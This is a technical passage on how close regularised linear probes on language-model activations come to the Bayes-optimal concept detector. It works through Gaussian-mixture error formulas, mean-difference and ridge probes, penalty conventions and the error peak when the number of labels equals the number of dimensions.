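# Regularised linear probes with few labels: how close they come to the Bayes-optimal concept detector

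## Linear probes, Gaussian clusters and the two meanings of "Bayes-optimal"

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen neural network to detect a concept. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists concepts from recent work on language models, including sentiment, truthfulness, hallucination and refusal. The usual input is the residual stream, the vector of width d that a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) carries from layer to layer for each token (a word or part of one).

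A text of 200 tokens produces 200 such vectors at every layer, and a probe has to reduce them to a single score. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token's vector, as a summary of the sentence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores. The score for one activation x is w·x + b, where w holds d weights and b is a constant called the bias. A threshold turns the final score into a yes or a no. Kramár and colleagues built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, where a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal reply. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add very little computation.

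Probing projects use anywhere from a handful of labels to about a thousand, and at most of these sizes the probe has more weights than labelled examples. For example, *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) probes six open models for the misconceptions behind wrong answers to school mathematics questions. The models' activations have between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, while the labelled set has 565 examples spread over 23 misconceptions, with 15 to 54 examples each. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 452 examples for training, so the sample ratio n/d (labelled examples over activation dimensions) is between 0.11 and 0.22. When a probe has more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of w fit the training labels perfectly, and in practice a penalty on large weights determines which one is used.

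### The objective and its penalty

Write y = +1 for an example that has the concept and y = −1 for one that lacks it. The probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The argument of the loss ℓ is the margin, v = y(w·x + b). It is positive when the example falls on the correct side of the boundary. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which leaves the bias alone. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, whose formulas supply much of the relevant theory, concentrate on three losses:

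- square: ℓ(v) = ½(1 − v)²
- hinge: ℓ(v) = max(0, 1 − v)
- logistic: ℓ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v))

The square loss is smallest when the margin is 1, and it is as large for a margin of 3 as for a margin of −1. With the penalty added, it gives the ridge classifier. The hinge loss, used in the support vector machine, is zero once the margin reaches 1, so examples with larger margins don't affect the fit. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is the usual choice for probes, partly because it allows the score to be converted into a probability.

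Most practitioners never touch λ directly. They call scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, a routine in a widely used Python library, and it takes a number C, the inverse of the regularisation strength, with a default of 1.0. The routine minimises C times the summed loss plus ½‖w‖². Dividing through by nC gives the objective above, with

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{nC}.$$

So the default is λ = 0.01 with 100 labels and λ = 0.001 with 1,000. Collecting more data without changing C weakens the penalty relative to the average loss.

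Many researchers leave C at its default of 1. Kavuri and colleagues did, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fixed C at 1 before evaluation and trained 7,744 classifiers with it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of models that control robots, trained its probes by minimising a summed logistic loss plus ½‖w‖², which is equivalent to C = 1. A theory ought to settle whether 1/n is a sensible penalty for a probe in several thousand dimensions.

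Penalties need care to compare between papers because the conventions can differ by large factors. Kavuri and colleagues' appendix gives the objective as the average loss plus ‖W‖²/(2C), which would mean λ = 1 at C = 1. But they fitted the probes with scikit-learn, which applies λ ≈ 0.002 at that C with 452 training examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the penalty α‖w‖², without the factor of one half. Mignacco and colleagues sum the loss over examples and divide the inputs by √d, so their penalty of 1 at n/d = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10 here.

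| Source | Objective as written | λ in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | C × summed loss + ½‖w‖² | 1/(nC) |
| Gao and colleagues | average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖² | the same λ |
| *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* | average loss + α‖w‖² | 2α |
| Mignacco and colleagues | summed loss on inputs divided by √d, + (λ′/2)‖w‖² | λ′ × d/n |

Gao and colleagues' untuned baseline uses λ = 1/n, which is equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. When they tune λ on part of the data and then refit on more of it, they reduce λ in inverse proportion to the sample size, which keeps C constant.

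The effect of a given penalty λ depends on the scale of the inputs. If every activation is multiplied by 10, the same classifier needs weights a tenth as long, so the equivalent λ is 100 times larger. Probing studies usually handle this by standardising the activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. This fixes the scale of each coordinate but doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates, which matter a good deal when the penalty is strong.

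### Two overlapping clusters

To predict a probe's error one needs a model of the activations. The simplest useful one puts each class in its own Gaussian cloud:

$$x = y\,\mu + \sigma z ,$$

where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Positive examples scatter around +μ and negative ones around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The separation s = ‖μ‖/σ is half the distance between the class means in units of the noise. Mignacco and colleagues parametrise the same thing by a noise variance Δ, with s = 1/√Δ.

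Projecting both clouds onto the line through their means gives two bell curves with centres 2s standard deviations apart. About 16% of each curve lies on the wrong side of the midpoint at s = 1, about 2.3% at s = 2, and about 0.1% at s = 3. Because the clusters overlap, some errors are unavoidable.

In the full space, with d = 4,000 and s = 2, a typical activation lies about 63 noise units from the mean of its own class, while the two class means are only 4 units apart. The classes are like two large balls, one shifted very slightly from the other, and the probe can use only that shift to tell them apart.

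The model has one great convenience. For any fixed w, the score of a positive example is a Gaussian variable with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the classes are equally common and the bias is zero, the error on new examples is therefore

$$\text{error}=\Phi(-s\cos\theta),$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and θ is the angle between w and μ. The loss, the penalty and the number of labels can affect the error only by changing that angle. With unequal classes the bias matters as well.

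Real activations do not form two spherical clusters. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues, 2021) derives error formulas for any finite number of Gaussian clusters with arbitrary means and covariances, so the theory is not limited to a single σ. Another simplification, the teacher–student model, replaces the clusters with one Gaussian cloud of inputs, and a hidden direction determines how likely each input is to have a positive label. Gao and colleagues use this model in their analysis but say they do not offer it as an exact description of language-model activations. Its formulas are not interchangeable with those of the cluster model.

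### Why let n and d grow together

Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n go to infinity. In that limit, w converges to the right answer, textbook formulas describe the remaining uncertainty, and the default penalty of 1/n shrinks to zero. These results don't help when there is only a tenth of an example per dimension. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, showed that once the number of features is a non-negligible fraction of n, unpenalised logistic regression overestimates real effects and the usual p-values are badly wrong. The problem is worse with more dimensions than examples, because the training classes can then nearly always be separated perfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that scaling up a separating w indefinitely then drives the logistic loss towards zero, so no finite solution exists without a penalty.

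The alternative is the proportional limit, where n and d both go to infinity while n/d stays fixed. Loureiro and colleagues list it among their formal assumptions. Unlike in the classical limit, the angle θ does not shrink to zero, because the number of directions in which w can be wrong grows along with the number of examples. Random variation between samples still averages out over thousands of coordinates, so θ converges to a value that depends on n/d, s, λ and the class proportions. A probe with 400 labels in 4,000 dimensions should therefore have the same error as one with 800 labels in 8,000, provided the other quantities are the same.

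The formulas assume that both the dimension d and the number of labels n go to infinity. Mignacco and colleagues compared them with simulations at d = 1,000 and found close agreement, which suggests that finite d is not a problem for activations several times wider. Small n is more of a concern. With ten labels, the error still depends on which examples happen to be drawn, and the formulas give only the typical error, not the spread around it.

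### Oracle error and attainable Bayes error

Someone who knows the two class distributions exactly can set w = μ, so θ = 0 and the error is Φ(−s). This oracle error comes only from overlap between the classes, so more labels cannot lower it. Kavuri and colleagues' data contain a clear example of such overlap. One of their probes uses only the activation from the question, before any answer option. In 53 of the 391 questions, two wrong options carry different misconception labels but share the same activation, so no classifier can get both right.

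A practitioner with n labels has to estimate μ from them. The attainable Bayes error is the lowest expected error that any method can reach from those n examples, given a prior over μ. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, distinguish the two quantities and give a formula for each.

For s = 2 and d = 4,000, the oracle error is 2.3% regardless of the number of labels. Lelarge and Miolane's formula gives an attainable Bayes error of about 35% with 40 labels, 12.4% with 500 and 3.7% with 4,000. With 500 labels, the direction of μ can be estimated only to within about 55 degrees, and no procedure, linear or otherwise, does better on average.

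When Mignacco and colleagues report that a regularised classifier reaches Bayes-optimal performance, they mean the attainable error, which they define as the lowest possible test error given the n samples and the constants of the model, with the position of the cluster centres unknown. In the example with 500 labels, a probe with 12.4% error is therefore Bayes-optimal. Tuning λ can bring a badly regularised probe down to 12.4%, but getting closer to the oracle's 2.3% takes more labels or better prior knowledge. The two error rates are easy to confuse when reading their abstract, which mentions an oracle in one sentence and Bayes-optimality two sentences later.

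The "lowest" error is the lowest only for a given prior, and both papers use one in which every direction of μ is equally likely. A researcher with good reason to expect the concept in some small set of directions has a different prior and a lower attainable error, and could beat the "optimal" figure without contradicting any theorem.

What counts as "Bayes-optimal" also depends on how the labelled examples were drawn. The theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, an assumption that routinely fails for deployed probes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. The choice of negatives matters just as much. Their harmful prompts closely resemble legitimate requests about defensive security, and are less like ordinary coding questions. Replacing one kind of negative with the other moves the negative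 class mean, which changes μ, s and the best direction for w. The Bayes-optimal detector of cyberattack requests is therefore defined only once someone specifies which harmless requests it must tell them apart from. Kavuri and colleagues deliberately included a milder shift in their evaluation by testing each probe on mathematical topics absent from its training data.

### What would count as success

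The theory is useful to a practitioner if it correctly predicts three things for real activations: at least roughly, the λ that minimises a probe's error; the shape of the error curve as n/d and λ change, including any bumps; and how far the error of a well-regularised probe remains above the attainable Bayes error.

Gao and colleagues took 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, varied n by subsampling, and compared accuracy with a predictor inspired by their teacher–student theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86, using the best value over a grid of penalties. They read this as evidence that n/d governs accuracy. The evidence is weak because d is constant within each combination, so n/d and n rise together, and almost any formula that predicts higher accuracy with more labels would rank the results well. Separating the effect of n/d from that of n would require models of different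 widths, or a prediction less obvious than that more data helps.

The remaining gap is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody knows the true distribution of a language model's activations and the attainable error has to be calculated from estimates of s. The obvious estimate, half the distance between the two sample means, is badly biased because noise in the means adds to the distance. With 500 labels split evenly between the classes, d = 4,000 and a true s of 2, this estimate is near 3.5 noise units. Plugging 3.5 into the oracle formula gives an error of about 0.02%, roughly a hundred times too low.

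## The lowest error attainable from a given number of labels

Noise in the two sample means moves them apart and also tilts the line between them. When the two spherical clusters are equally common and the direction of μ is unknown in advance, this tilt determines the attainable Bayes error. The best possible detector is then the mean-difference probe, which needs no optimiser and has no penalty to tune. Its direction is the average positive activation minus the average negative one.

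### The error of the mean-difference probe

Suppose half of the n labelled examples are positive. Halving the mean difference leaves its direction alone and gives

$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

Now substitute the model x = yμ + σz. Because y² = 1, each term in the sum equals μ plus σyz, and flipping the sign of a symmetric noise vector doesn't change its distribution. Every labelled example is therefore one noisy copy of μ, and averaging n copies gives

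$$w=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g ,$$

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

The angle θ between w and μ depends on the dot product w·μ and on the length of w. Noise barely affects the dot product, since only the component of g along μ enters it. At s = 2 and n = 64 the random part is about 6% of the total, so w·μ ≈ s²σ². The length is another matter, because the noise in all d directions adds up. The squared length of g is close to d, so ‖w‖² ≈ σ²(s² + d/n). Dividing,

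$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}} .$$

Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, give the error of any linear classifier when the noise has covariance C, namely Q(w·μ/√(wᵀCw)), where Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) is the upper tail of the normal distribution. With equal noise this reduces to the earlier Φ(−s cos θ), and so

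$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}}\right).$$

Mignacco et al. and Lelarge and Miolane arrive at the same expression in their own notation. The expression is much older. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, report that one historian credits it to unpublished work by Kolmogorov in 1967 and another to a paper by Raudys from the same year.

The denominator √(s² + d/n) is half the distance between the two sample means, in noise units. Squaring this half-distance and subtracting d/n therefore corrects the bias in the estimate of s. In the earlier example with 500 labels, the half-distance of 3.5 has a square of about 12, and subtracting d/n = 8 leaves the correct s² = 4. The corrected estimate is imprecise when labels are scarce. At n = 64 and d = 4,096, the estimate of s² has a standard error of about 1.5, so a true value of 4 could easily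 come out as 2.5 or 5.5.

The same denominator explains why training accuracy is useless here. Each training example adds its own noise to w, which raises that example's score, so the training error is about Q(√(s² + d/n)). With 64 labels and s = 2, this is Q(8.2), which is practically zero, while the same probe's error on new examples is 31%.

The derivation places the midpoint between the classes at the origin. In practice one has to estimate it from the sample means, which shifts the threshold by about 1/√n noise units. At n = 64 this adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point to the error.

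### Why no method does better

The best guess for a new activation x is whichever label y has the higher posterior probability given the training data. For a fixed μ, the joint density of the training set and the new example is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(n w+y x)\cdot\mu}{\sigma^2}-\frac{(n+1)\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Nobody knows μ, so average this over all its directions, each equally likely. The second term depends only on the length of μ and is the same for both labels. As for the first, pairing each direction with its opposite turns the average of exponentials into an average of hyperbolic cosines, which depends only on the length of nw + yx and grows with it. The more probable label is therefore the one that makes nw + yx longer. Since

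$$\|nw+yx\|^2=n^2\|w\|^2+\|x\|^2+2n\,y\,(w\cdot x),$$

that label is the sign of w·x, which is exactly what the mean-difference probe outputs.

The argument holds for every n and d, and for any distribution of the length of μ. It also covers nonlinear classifiers, so a neural network or an ensemble trained on the same n activations could not have a lower expected error. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, prove that averaging each class is also Bayes-optimal with more than two equally common classes, and note that it gives the same classifications as least squares with an infinitely strong penalty.

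The error of the mean-difference probe depends only on the length of μ, so it is the same whether μ points in a random direction or in the direction it has in a real model. A method that beats this probe for some directions must do worse for others, so there is no reason to prefer that method without knowing which directions are likely. Worst-case analysis gives the same answer. For equal noise, Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021), in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, put the best guaranteed error at roughly exp(−r²/2), where r = s²/√(s² + d/n) is the quantity inside Q above.

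### What the formula gives at d = 4,096

| Labels n | n/d | Angle to μ at s = 2 | Attainable error at s = 2 | Attainable error at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.016 | 76° | 31.4% | 14.6% |
| 256 | 0.063 | 63° | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 45° | 7.9% | 0.63% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 27° | 3.7% | 0.22% |
| Oracle | – | 0° | 2.3% | 0.13% |

With 64 labels and s = 2, the best possible detector misclassifies nearly one example in three, about 14 times the oracle's error rate. Which examples are drawn hardly matters, since the true error has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across random sets of 64.

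Greater separation greatly reduces the number of labels needed. At s = 3, 64 labels give the same error as 393 labels at s = 2. Reaching 5% error takes about 2,140 labels at s = 2 and only 196 at s = 3. When labels are so scarce that d/n is much larger than s², the error is close to Q(s²√(n/d)). It then depends only on s⁴n/d, so doubling the separation lowers the error as much as using 16 times as many labels.

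A better-separated concept has a lower error, but that error is a larger multiple of the oracle's. With 64 labels, it is 14 times the oracle's at s = 2 and more than 100 times at s = 3. More labels could therefore reduce the error by a larger factor when the concept is well separated.

If s is 2 and the noise is equal in all directions, tuning the penalty λ can't improve a probe that has 31% error after training on 64 labels, because 31% is already the lowest attainable error. Dobriban and Wager show why for regularised discriminant analysis, which estimates the within-class covariance as well as the means. When the true noise is equal in all directions, their formula for cos θ splits into two factors. The first, s/√(s² + d/n), is the reduction from estimating the means, and it doesn't depend on λ. The second is the reduction from estimating the covariance, which an infinitely strong penalty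 removes. Tuning λ can therefore reverse only the second reduction.

Besides collecting more labels or using prior knowledge, the practitioner can look for activations with a larger s, for example by trying another layer or pooling tokens differently.

### Knowing roughly where to look

Rough knowledge of the direction can give lower error than training on a modest labelled set. If a probe for a related concept lies at 60 degrees to μ, using it unchanged with a threshold at the midpoint gives error Q(s cos 60°), which is 15.9% at s = 2. A mean-difference probe trained from scratch needs 341 labels to match that.

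The error is also lower if μ is known to lie in a particular k-dimensional subspace. Projecting the activations onto that subspace removes noise but no signal, so k replaces d in the formula. With k = 410, a tenth of the dimensions, 64 labels give 10.7% error instead of 31.4%. With k = 64, the same number of labels gives 3.7% error, which takes 4,096 labels when the subspace is unknown.

A researcher would usually know at most that the mean difference occupies few coordinates, not which ones. The standard tool for this case is an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares and so drives many weights to exactly zero. Loureiro and colleagues compared the two penalties on the square loss, each at its best strength, with a mean difference confined to a tenth of the coordinates. When those coordinates were no noisier than the rest, the L1 penalty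 gave a clearly lower error, but only above a certain n/d. When they were noisier, the two penalties performed about equally.

A rough calculation suggests why the L1 penalty needs a minimum number of labels. If s = 2 is spread evenly over 410 coordinates, each one shifts by about 0.1 noise units. With 64 labels, the average in every coordinate has a random error of 0.125 units, so the informative coordinates don't stand out from the 3,686 empty ones. With 1,024 labels, the random error falls to 0.03 units and most of the informative coordinates do stand out.

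The best L1 strength is also hard to guess. In Loureiro and colleagues' model, when the informative coordinates had at most a tenth of the noise variance of the others, the best L1 penalty at small n/d was vanishingly weak.

Sparsity also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the activations turns a vector with few non-zero entries into one with thousands, which removes the L1 advantage but doesn't affect the mean-difference probe or the squared-norm penalty. Using an L1 penalty on a probe therefore means assuming that the concept is sparse in the coordinates in use.

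### Finding the clusters with unlabelled activations

Activations are easier to collect than labels, so a researcher with 64 labelled prompts can often run the model on thousands of unlabelled ones. If the data form two clusters, the unlabelled examples carry information about where the clusters are. Lelarge and Miolane derive the lowest error any method can reach using both labelled and unlabelled examples, assuming that both come from the same mixture.

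Their equations can look forbidding, but they rearrange into the formula above with an effective number of labels in place of n. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, the attainable error is Q(t), where

$$t=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n+m\,h,\qquad h=\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(t^2+tZ)\big],$$

and Z is a standard normal variable. Each unlabelled example counts as a fraction h of a labelled one. The fraction depends on t, which measures how well the detector can guess the missing labels, and t in turn depends on h, so one has to solve for the two together. Better guesses make the unlabelled examples more informative about μ, which makes the guesses better again.

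At s = 2 and d = 4,096, adding 4,032 unlabelled activations to 64 labelled ones cuts the attainable error from 31.4% to 3.9%. Labelling all 4,096 would give 3.7%, so the unlabelled examples are worth almost 90% as much as labelled ones. Adding only 960 unlabelled examples to the same 64 labelled ones cuts the error to 9.6%.

Unlabelled activations help much less when the concept is weakly separated. At s = 1, the same 4,032 unlabelled activations help only about as much as 320 labels, reducing the error from 45% to 38.5%, whereas labelling all of them would reduce it to 24%. This is because unlabelled examples alone reveal the direction of μ only when there are more than about d/s⁴ of them, which is 256 at s = 2 but 4,096 at s = 1. Well below this threshold, they add little to the available labels. Lelarge and Miolane conclude that combining the two kinds of data clearly beats using either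 alone only in a rather narrow range.

Well above the threshold, labels are needed for little more than identifying the positive cluster. Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model*, shows that sorting examples into the two clusters becomes almost as easy without labels as with them, and gives a fast algorithm for it. The algorithm builds a matrix of the dot products between examples, sets its diagonal to zero, and takes an initial split from the leading eigenvector. It then repeatedly moves each example to the side with which it has the larger total dot product. A practitioner could run this on unlabelled activations and use the 64 labels to identify which side is positive.

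It is much less certain to find the right two sides. The theory assumes that the concept is the only thing dividing the data. Activations from varied prompts presumably also differ by topic, language and format, and any of these could produce a stronger split than the concept. Unlabelled examples would then sharpen the estimate of the wrong direction. Lelarge and Miolane cite earlier work in which unlabelled data raised the classification error because the assumed model was wrong. The drop from 31.4% to 3.9% is therefore a best case, which applies when the concept produces the strongest split, for instance when the prompts are matched on everything else.

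## Ridge classifiers and the error peak when labels equal dimensions

The mean-difference probe treats all directions of activation space alike. A ridge classifier, trained with the square loss and a squared-norm penalty, also adjusts for how much the training activations vary in each direction. If the noise is equal in all directions, this adjustment is unnecessary and can greatly increase the error. With 4,096 labels in 4,096 dimensions and almost no penalty, the ridge classifier's error approaches 50%. The mean-difference probe would have an error of 3.7% with the same labels at s = 2.

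### The ridge solution

Of the square, hinge and logistic losses, only the square loss has a minimum that one can write down directly. Suppose again that half the labelled examples are positive. Let x̄ be the average of all n activations, and let m be half the difference between the two class averages, so that m is the direction of the mean-difference probe. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

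$$w=(T+\lambda I)^{-1}m,\qquad b=-w\cdot\bar x,\qquad T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top},$$

where I is the identity matrix.

The matrix T describes variation around the overall average, so it mixes the spread within each class with the gap between the classes. For classes of equal size, T = S + mmᵀ, where S is the estimated within-class covariance. The term mmᵀ adds variance only along m. A standard identity for inverting such a sum, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives

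$$w=\frac{(S+\lambda I)^{-1}m}{1+m^{\top}(S+\lambda I)^{-1}m}.$$

The denominator is a single positive number, which changes the length of w but not its direction. The ridge classifier therefore has the same direction as regularised discriminant analysis with the same λ. Its bias also puts the threshold midway between the two class averages, as discriminant analysis does, so the two methods classify every activation identically. (Dobriban and Wager divide by n − 2 instead of n when they estimate the covariance, which rescales λ very slightly.)

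The ridge classifier is a standard rule for Gaussian clusters, with an estimated and regularised covariance in place of the true one. This is reassuring, because the square loss penalises large margins and so looks like a poor choice for classification.

The formula seems to require inverting a d × d matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries at d = 4,096. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, use an equivalent form that is much cheaper when labels are scarce. If the rows of X are the centred activations and y is the list of labels, then

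$$w=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+n\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

With 64 labels the matrix to invert is only 64 × 64, so trying dozens of penalties costs almost nothing.

### From the mean difference to an exact fit

As λ grows, S becomes negligible compared with λI, so w approaches m/λ. The weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches that of m, so the classifier becomes the mean-difference probe in the limit of infinite λ.

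If the classes are unequal, a very large λ can make the classifier assign every input to the larger class. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero but doesn't apply to the bias. With 33 positives and 31 negatives, the bias tends to 1/32 as λ grows, so eventually every input gets a positive score. Mignacco and colleagues saw this at very large λ in simulations where chance had made the classes slightly unequal. The direction of w is still fine, so keeping w and moving the threshold to the midpoint between the class averages fixes the problem.

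At the other extreme, λ goes to zero. If n is at least d + 2, S has an inverse and the direction becomes S⁻¹m. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical method for separating two Gaussian classes.

If n is smaller than d, S has no inverse. The n training activations deviate from their class averages in only n − 2 independent directions, and S is zero in all directions orthogonal to those. In these orthogonal directions (S + λI)⁻¹ multiplies m by 1/λ, so as λ shrinks, the direction of w approaches that of the part of m that lies in them. Along this limiting direction, all training examples of the same class have exactly the same score.

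As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector w that gives every positive training example a score of exactly 1 and every negative one exactly −1. Gradient descent on the unpenalised square loss, started from zero weights, converges to the same solution, so training without a penalty still selects one particular probe from the infinitely many that fit.

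### The price of estimating the covariance

Dobriban and Wager's split of cos θ into a factor for the means and a factor for the covariance can now be written out in full. Take the noise variance as 1, which standardising the activations roughly ensures. Their Corollary 3.3 then becomes

$$\cos\theta=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}}\;K,\qquad K=\sqrt{\frac{1+(d/n)\,\lambda\tau^2}{1+(d/n)\,\tau}} .$$

Here τ is the average eigenvalue of (S + λI)⁻¹, for which random matrix theory supplies a closed form:

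$$\tau=\frac{d/n-1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-d/n+\lambda)^2+4\lambda d/n}}{2\lambda d/n}.$$

The error is Q(s cos θ), where s cos θ is the separation along the probe's direction. The covariance factor K, which depends only on λ and n/d, determines how much a given penalty raises the error.

Since K does not depend on s, a well-separated concept and a faint one lose the same fraction of their remaining separation. K is below 1 for every finite λ and approaches 1 as λ goes to infinity, so for equal noise the best penalty is infinite at every sample size. Mignacco and colleagues prove the same result for balanced clusters by a different method, a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes.

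The conclusion depends on the cluster model and on equal noise variances. If the variances differ, S contains useful information and a milder penalty can work better. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) studies the teacher–student model and also finds a peak of 50% error at n = d for the unpenalised square loss, but the best ridge penalty in this model is finite.

### Why the error peaks at n = d

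With as many labels as dimensions, the covariance factor simplifies to

$$K=\frac{2\,[\lambda(\lambda+4)]^{1/4}}{\sqrt{\lambda}+\sqrt{\lambda+4}} .$$

At s = 2, the separation left after estimating the means is 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, and the error is Q(1.79K). The last column of the table gives the number of labels the mean-difference probe would need to have the same error at d = 4,096.

| Penalty λ | K | Error with 4,096 labels | Equivalent labels for the mean-difference probe |
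|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4,096 | 0.175 | 37.7% | 26 |
| 0.01 | 0.426 | 22.3% | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.684 | 11.1% | 611 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 4.9% | 2,209 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 3.7% | 3,956 |
| Infinite | 1 | 3.7% | 4,096 |

The first row uses λ = 1/n, the default penalty in scikit-learn's logistic regression. In a ridge classifier at n = d, this penalty would keep only 26 labels' worth of information. For small λ, K is close to √2 λ^(1/4), so as λ goes to zero, K does too and the error approaches 50%, however large s is.

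The error peak comes from dividing by badly estimated variances. The true within-class variance is 1 in every direction, but when n exceeds d the eigenvalues of S spread out between about (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². They range from 0.09 to 2.9 with twice as many labels as dimensions, and from practically 0 to 4 when the two numbers are equal.

The ridge classifier divides each component of m by the corresponding eigenvalue plus λ. Because m is about equally noisy in every direction, dividing by a sum near zero greatly magnifies the noise in the few directions where the training examples happened to vary least. Those directions then dominate w. New activations vary as much in those directions as in any other, so their scores are mostly noise.

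At λ = 0.01, the divisors still range from 0.01 to 4.01, a 400-fold difference. At λ = 1 they range from 1 to 5. At λ = 10 they range from 10 to 14, so dividing by them hardly changes the direction of m.

### Fewer labels than dimensions

Below n = d, a short geometric argument gives the error of the unpenalised probe. Its direction is Pm, where P projects onto the roughly d − n directions in which no training example deviates from its class average. For Gaussian noise, the class averages are independent of the deviations around them. The projection is therefore onto a random subspace unrelated to m or μ, and it keeps a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of either vector. Hence

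$$w\cdot\mu\approx\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)s^2\sigma^2,\qquad \|w\|^2\approx\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\sigma^2\Big(s^2+\frac dn\Big),$$

and dividing the first by σ‖w‖ gives

$$s\cos\theta\approx\sqrt{1-\frac nd}\;\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n}} .$$

When n < d, the signal is multiplied by 1 − n/d and the noise by √(1 − n/d), so the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √(1 − n/d). Letting λ go to zero in Dobriban and Wager's K gives the same factor. When n > d, the factor for Fisher's discriminant is √(1 − d/n), which Dobriban and Wager credit to a 1970 paper by Deev. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) derives formulas for both cases that simplify to these factors. Its simulations with 500 examples, averaged over 300 random datasets, closely match the predictions.

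The table gives the ridge classifier's error at s = 2 for several sample ratios.

| n/d | λ → 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| 1/4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 9.6% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 1/2 | 12.4% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 11.1% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

At n/d = 1/40, or about 102 labels in 4,096 dimensions, removing the penalty reduces the remaining separation by 1.3%. This raises the error by about a quarter of a percentage point, as much as losing three labels would. The training examples span only a fortieth of the space, so the penalty can hardly change the direction of w. In this idealised case, a practitioner with 100 labels has little to gain from tuning λ.

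An unpenalised ridge classifier loses more of its remaining separation as n/d rises. At the ratios of 0.11 to 0.22 in Kavuri and colleagues' misconception data, it would lose between 6% and 12% if the noise were equal.

Without a penalty, more labels can make the probe worse. The factor √(1 − n/d) falls as n grows, and at s = 2 this fall outweighs the benefit of better estimates of the means once n/d passes 0.31. In 4,096 dimensions, the error reaches a minimum of 10.8% at about 1,266 labels, climbs to 50% at 4,096 labels, and returns to 10.8% only at about 7,260. A researcher who stopped at 4,000 labels might conclude that the concept was not linearly represented.

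A weak penalty can hide the peak without removing the excess error. At λ = 0.1, the error stays near 11% from 1,024 to 4,096 labels, so the learning curve appears to have levelled off. But the mean-difference probe's error falls by more than half over the same range.

Training accuracy does not reveal the peak. When n < d, the interpolator classifies every training example correctly by construction, and Kini and Thrampoulidis note that training error is also zero when n is somewhat larger than d.

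### The peak as the number of coordinates grows

Few probing projects have 4,000 labels, but the same peak occurs with far fewer when the probe uses fewer coordinates. The peak's position depends on the number of coordinates used, so a probe trained on 200 coordinates chosen in advance has its peak at 200 labels.

Kini and Thrampoulidis study this version of the problem, fixing n and varying the number of coordinates p. Suppose that there are 1,024 labels, and that a separation of s = 2 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. Using p of them leaves a squared separation of 4p/4,096, and the formulas above give these errors:

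| Coordinates used | Unpenalised ridge | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36.2% | 30.9% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24.0% |
| 2,048 | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| 4,096 | 11.0% | 7.9% |

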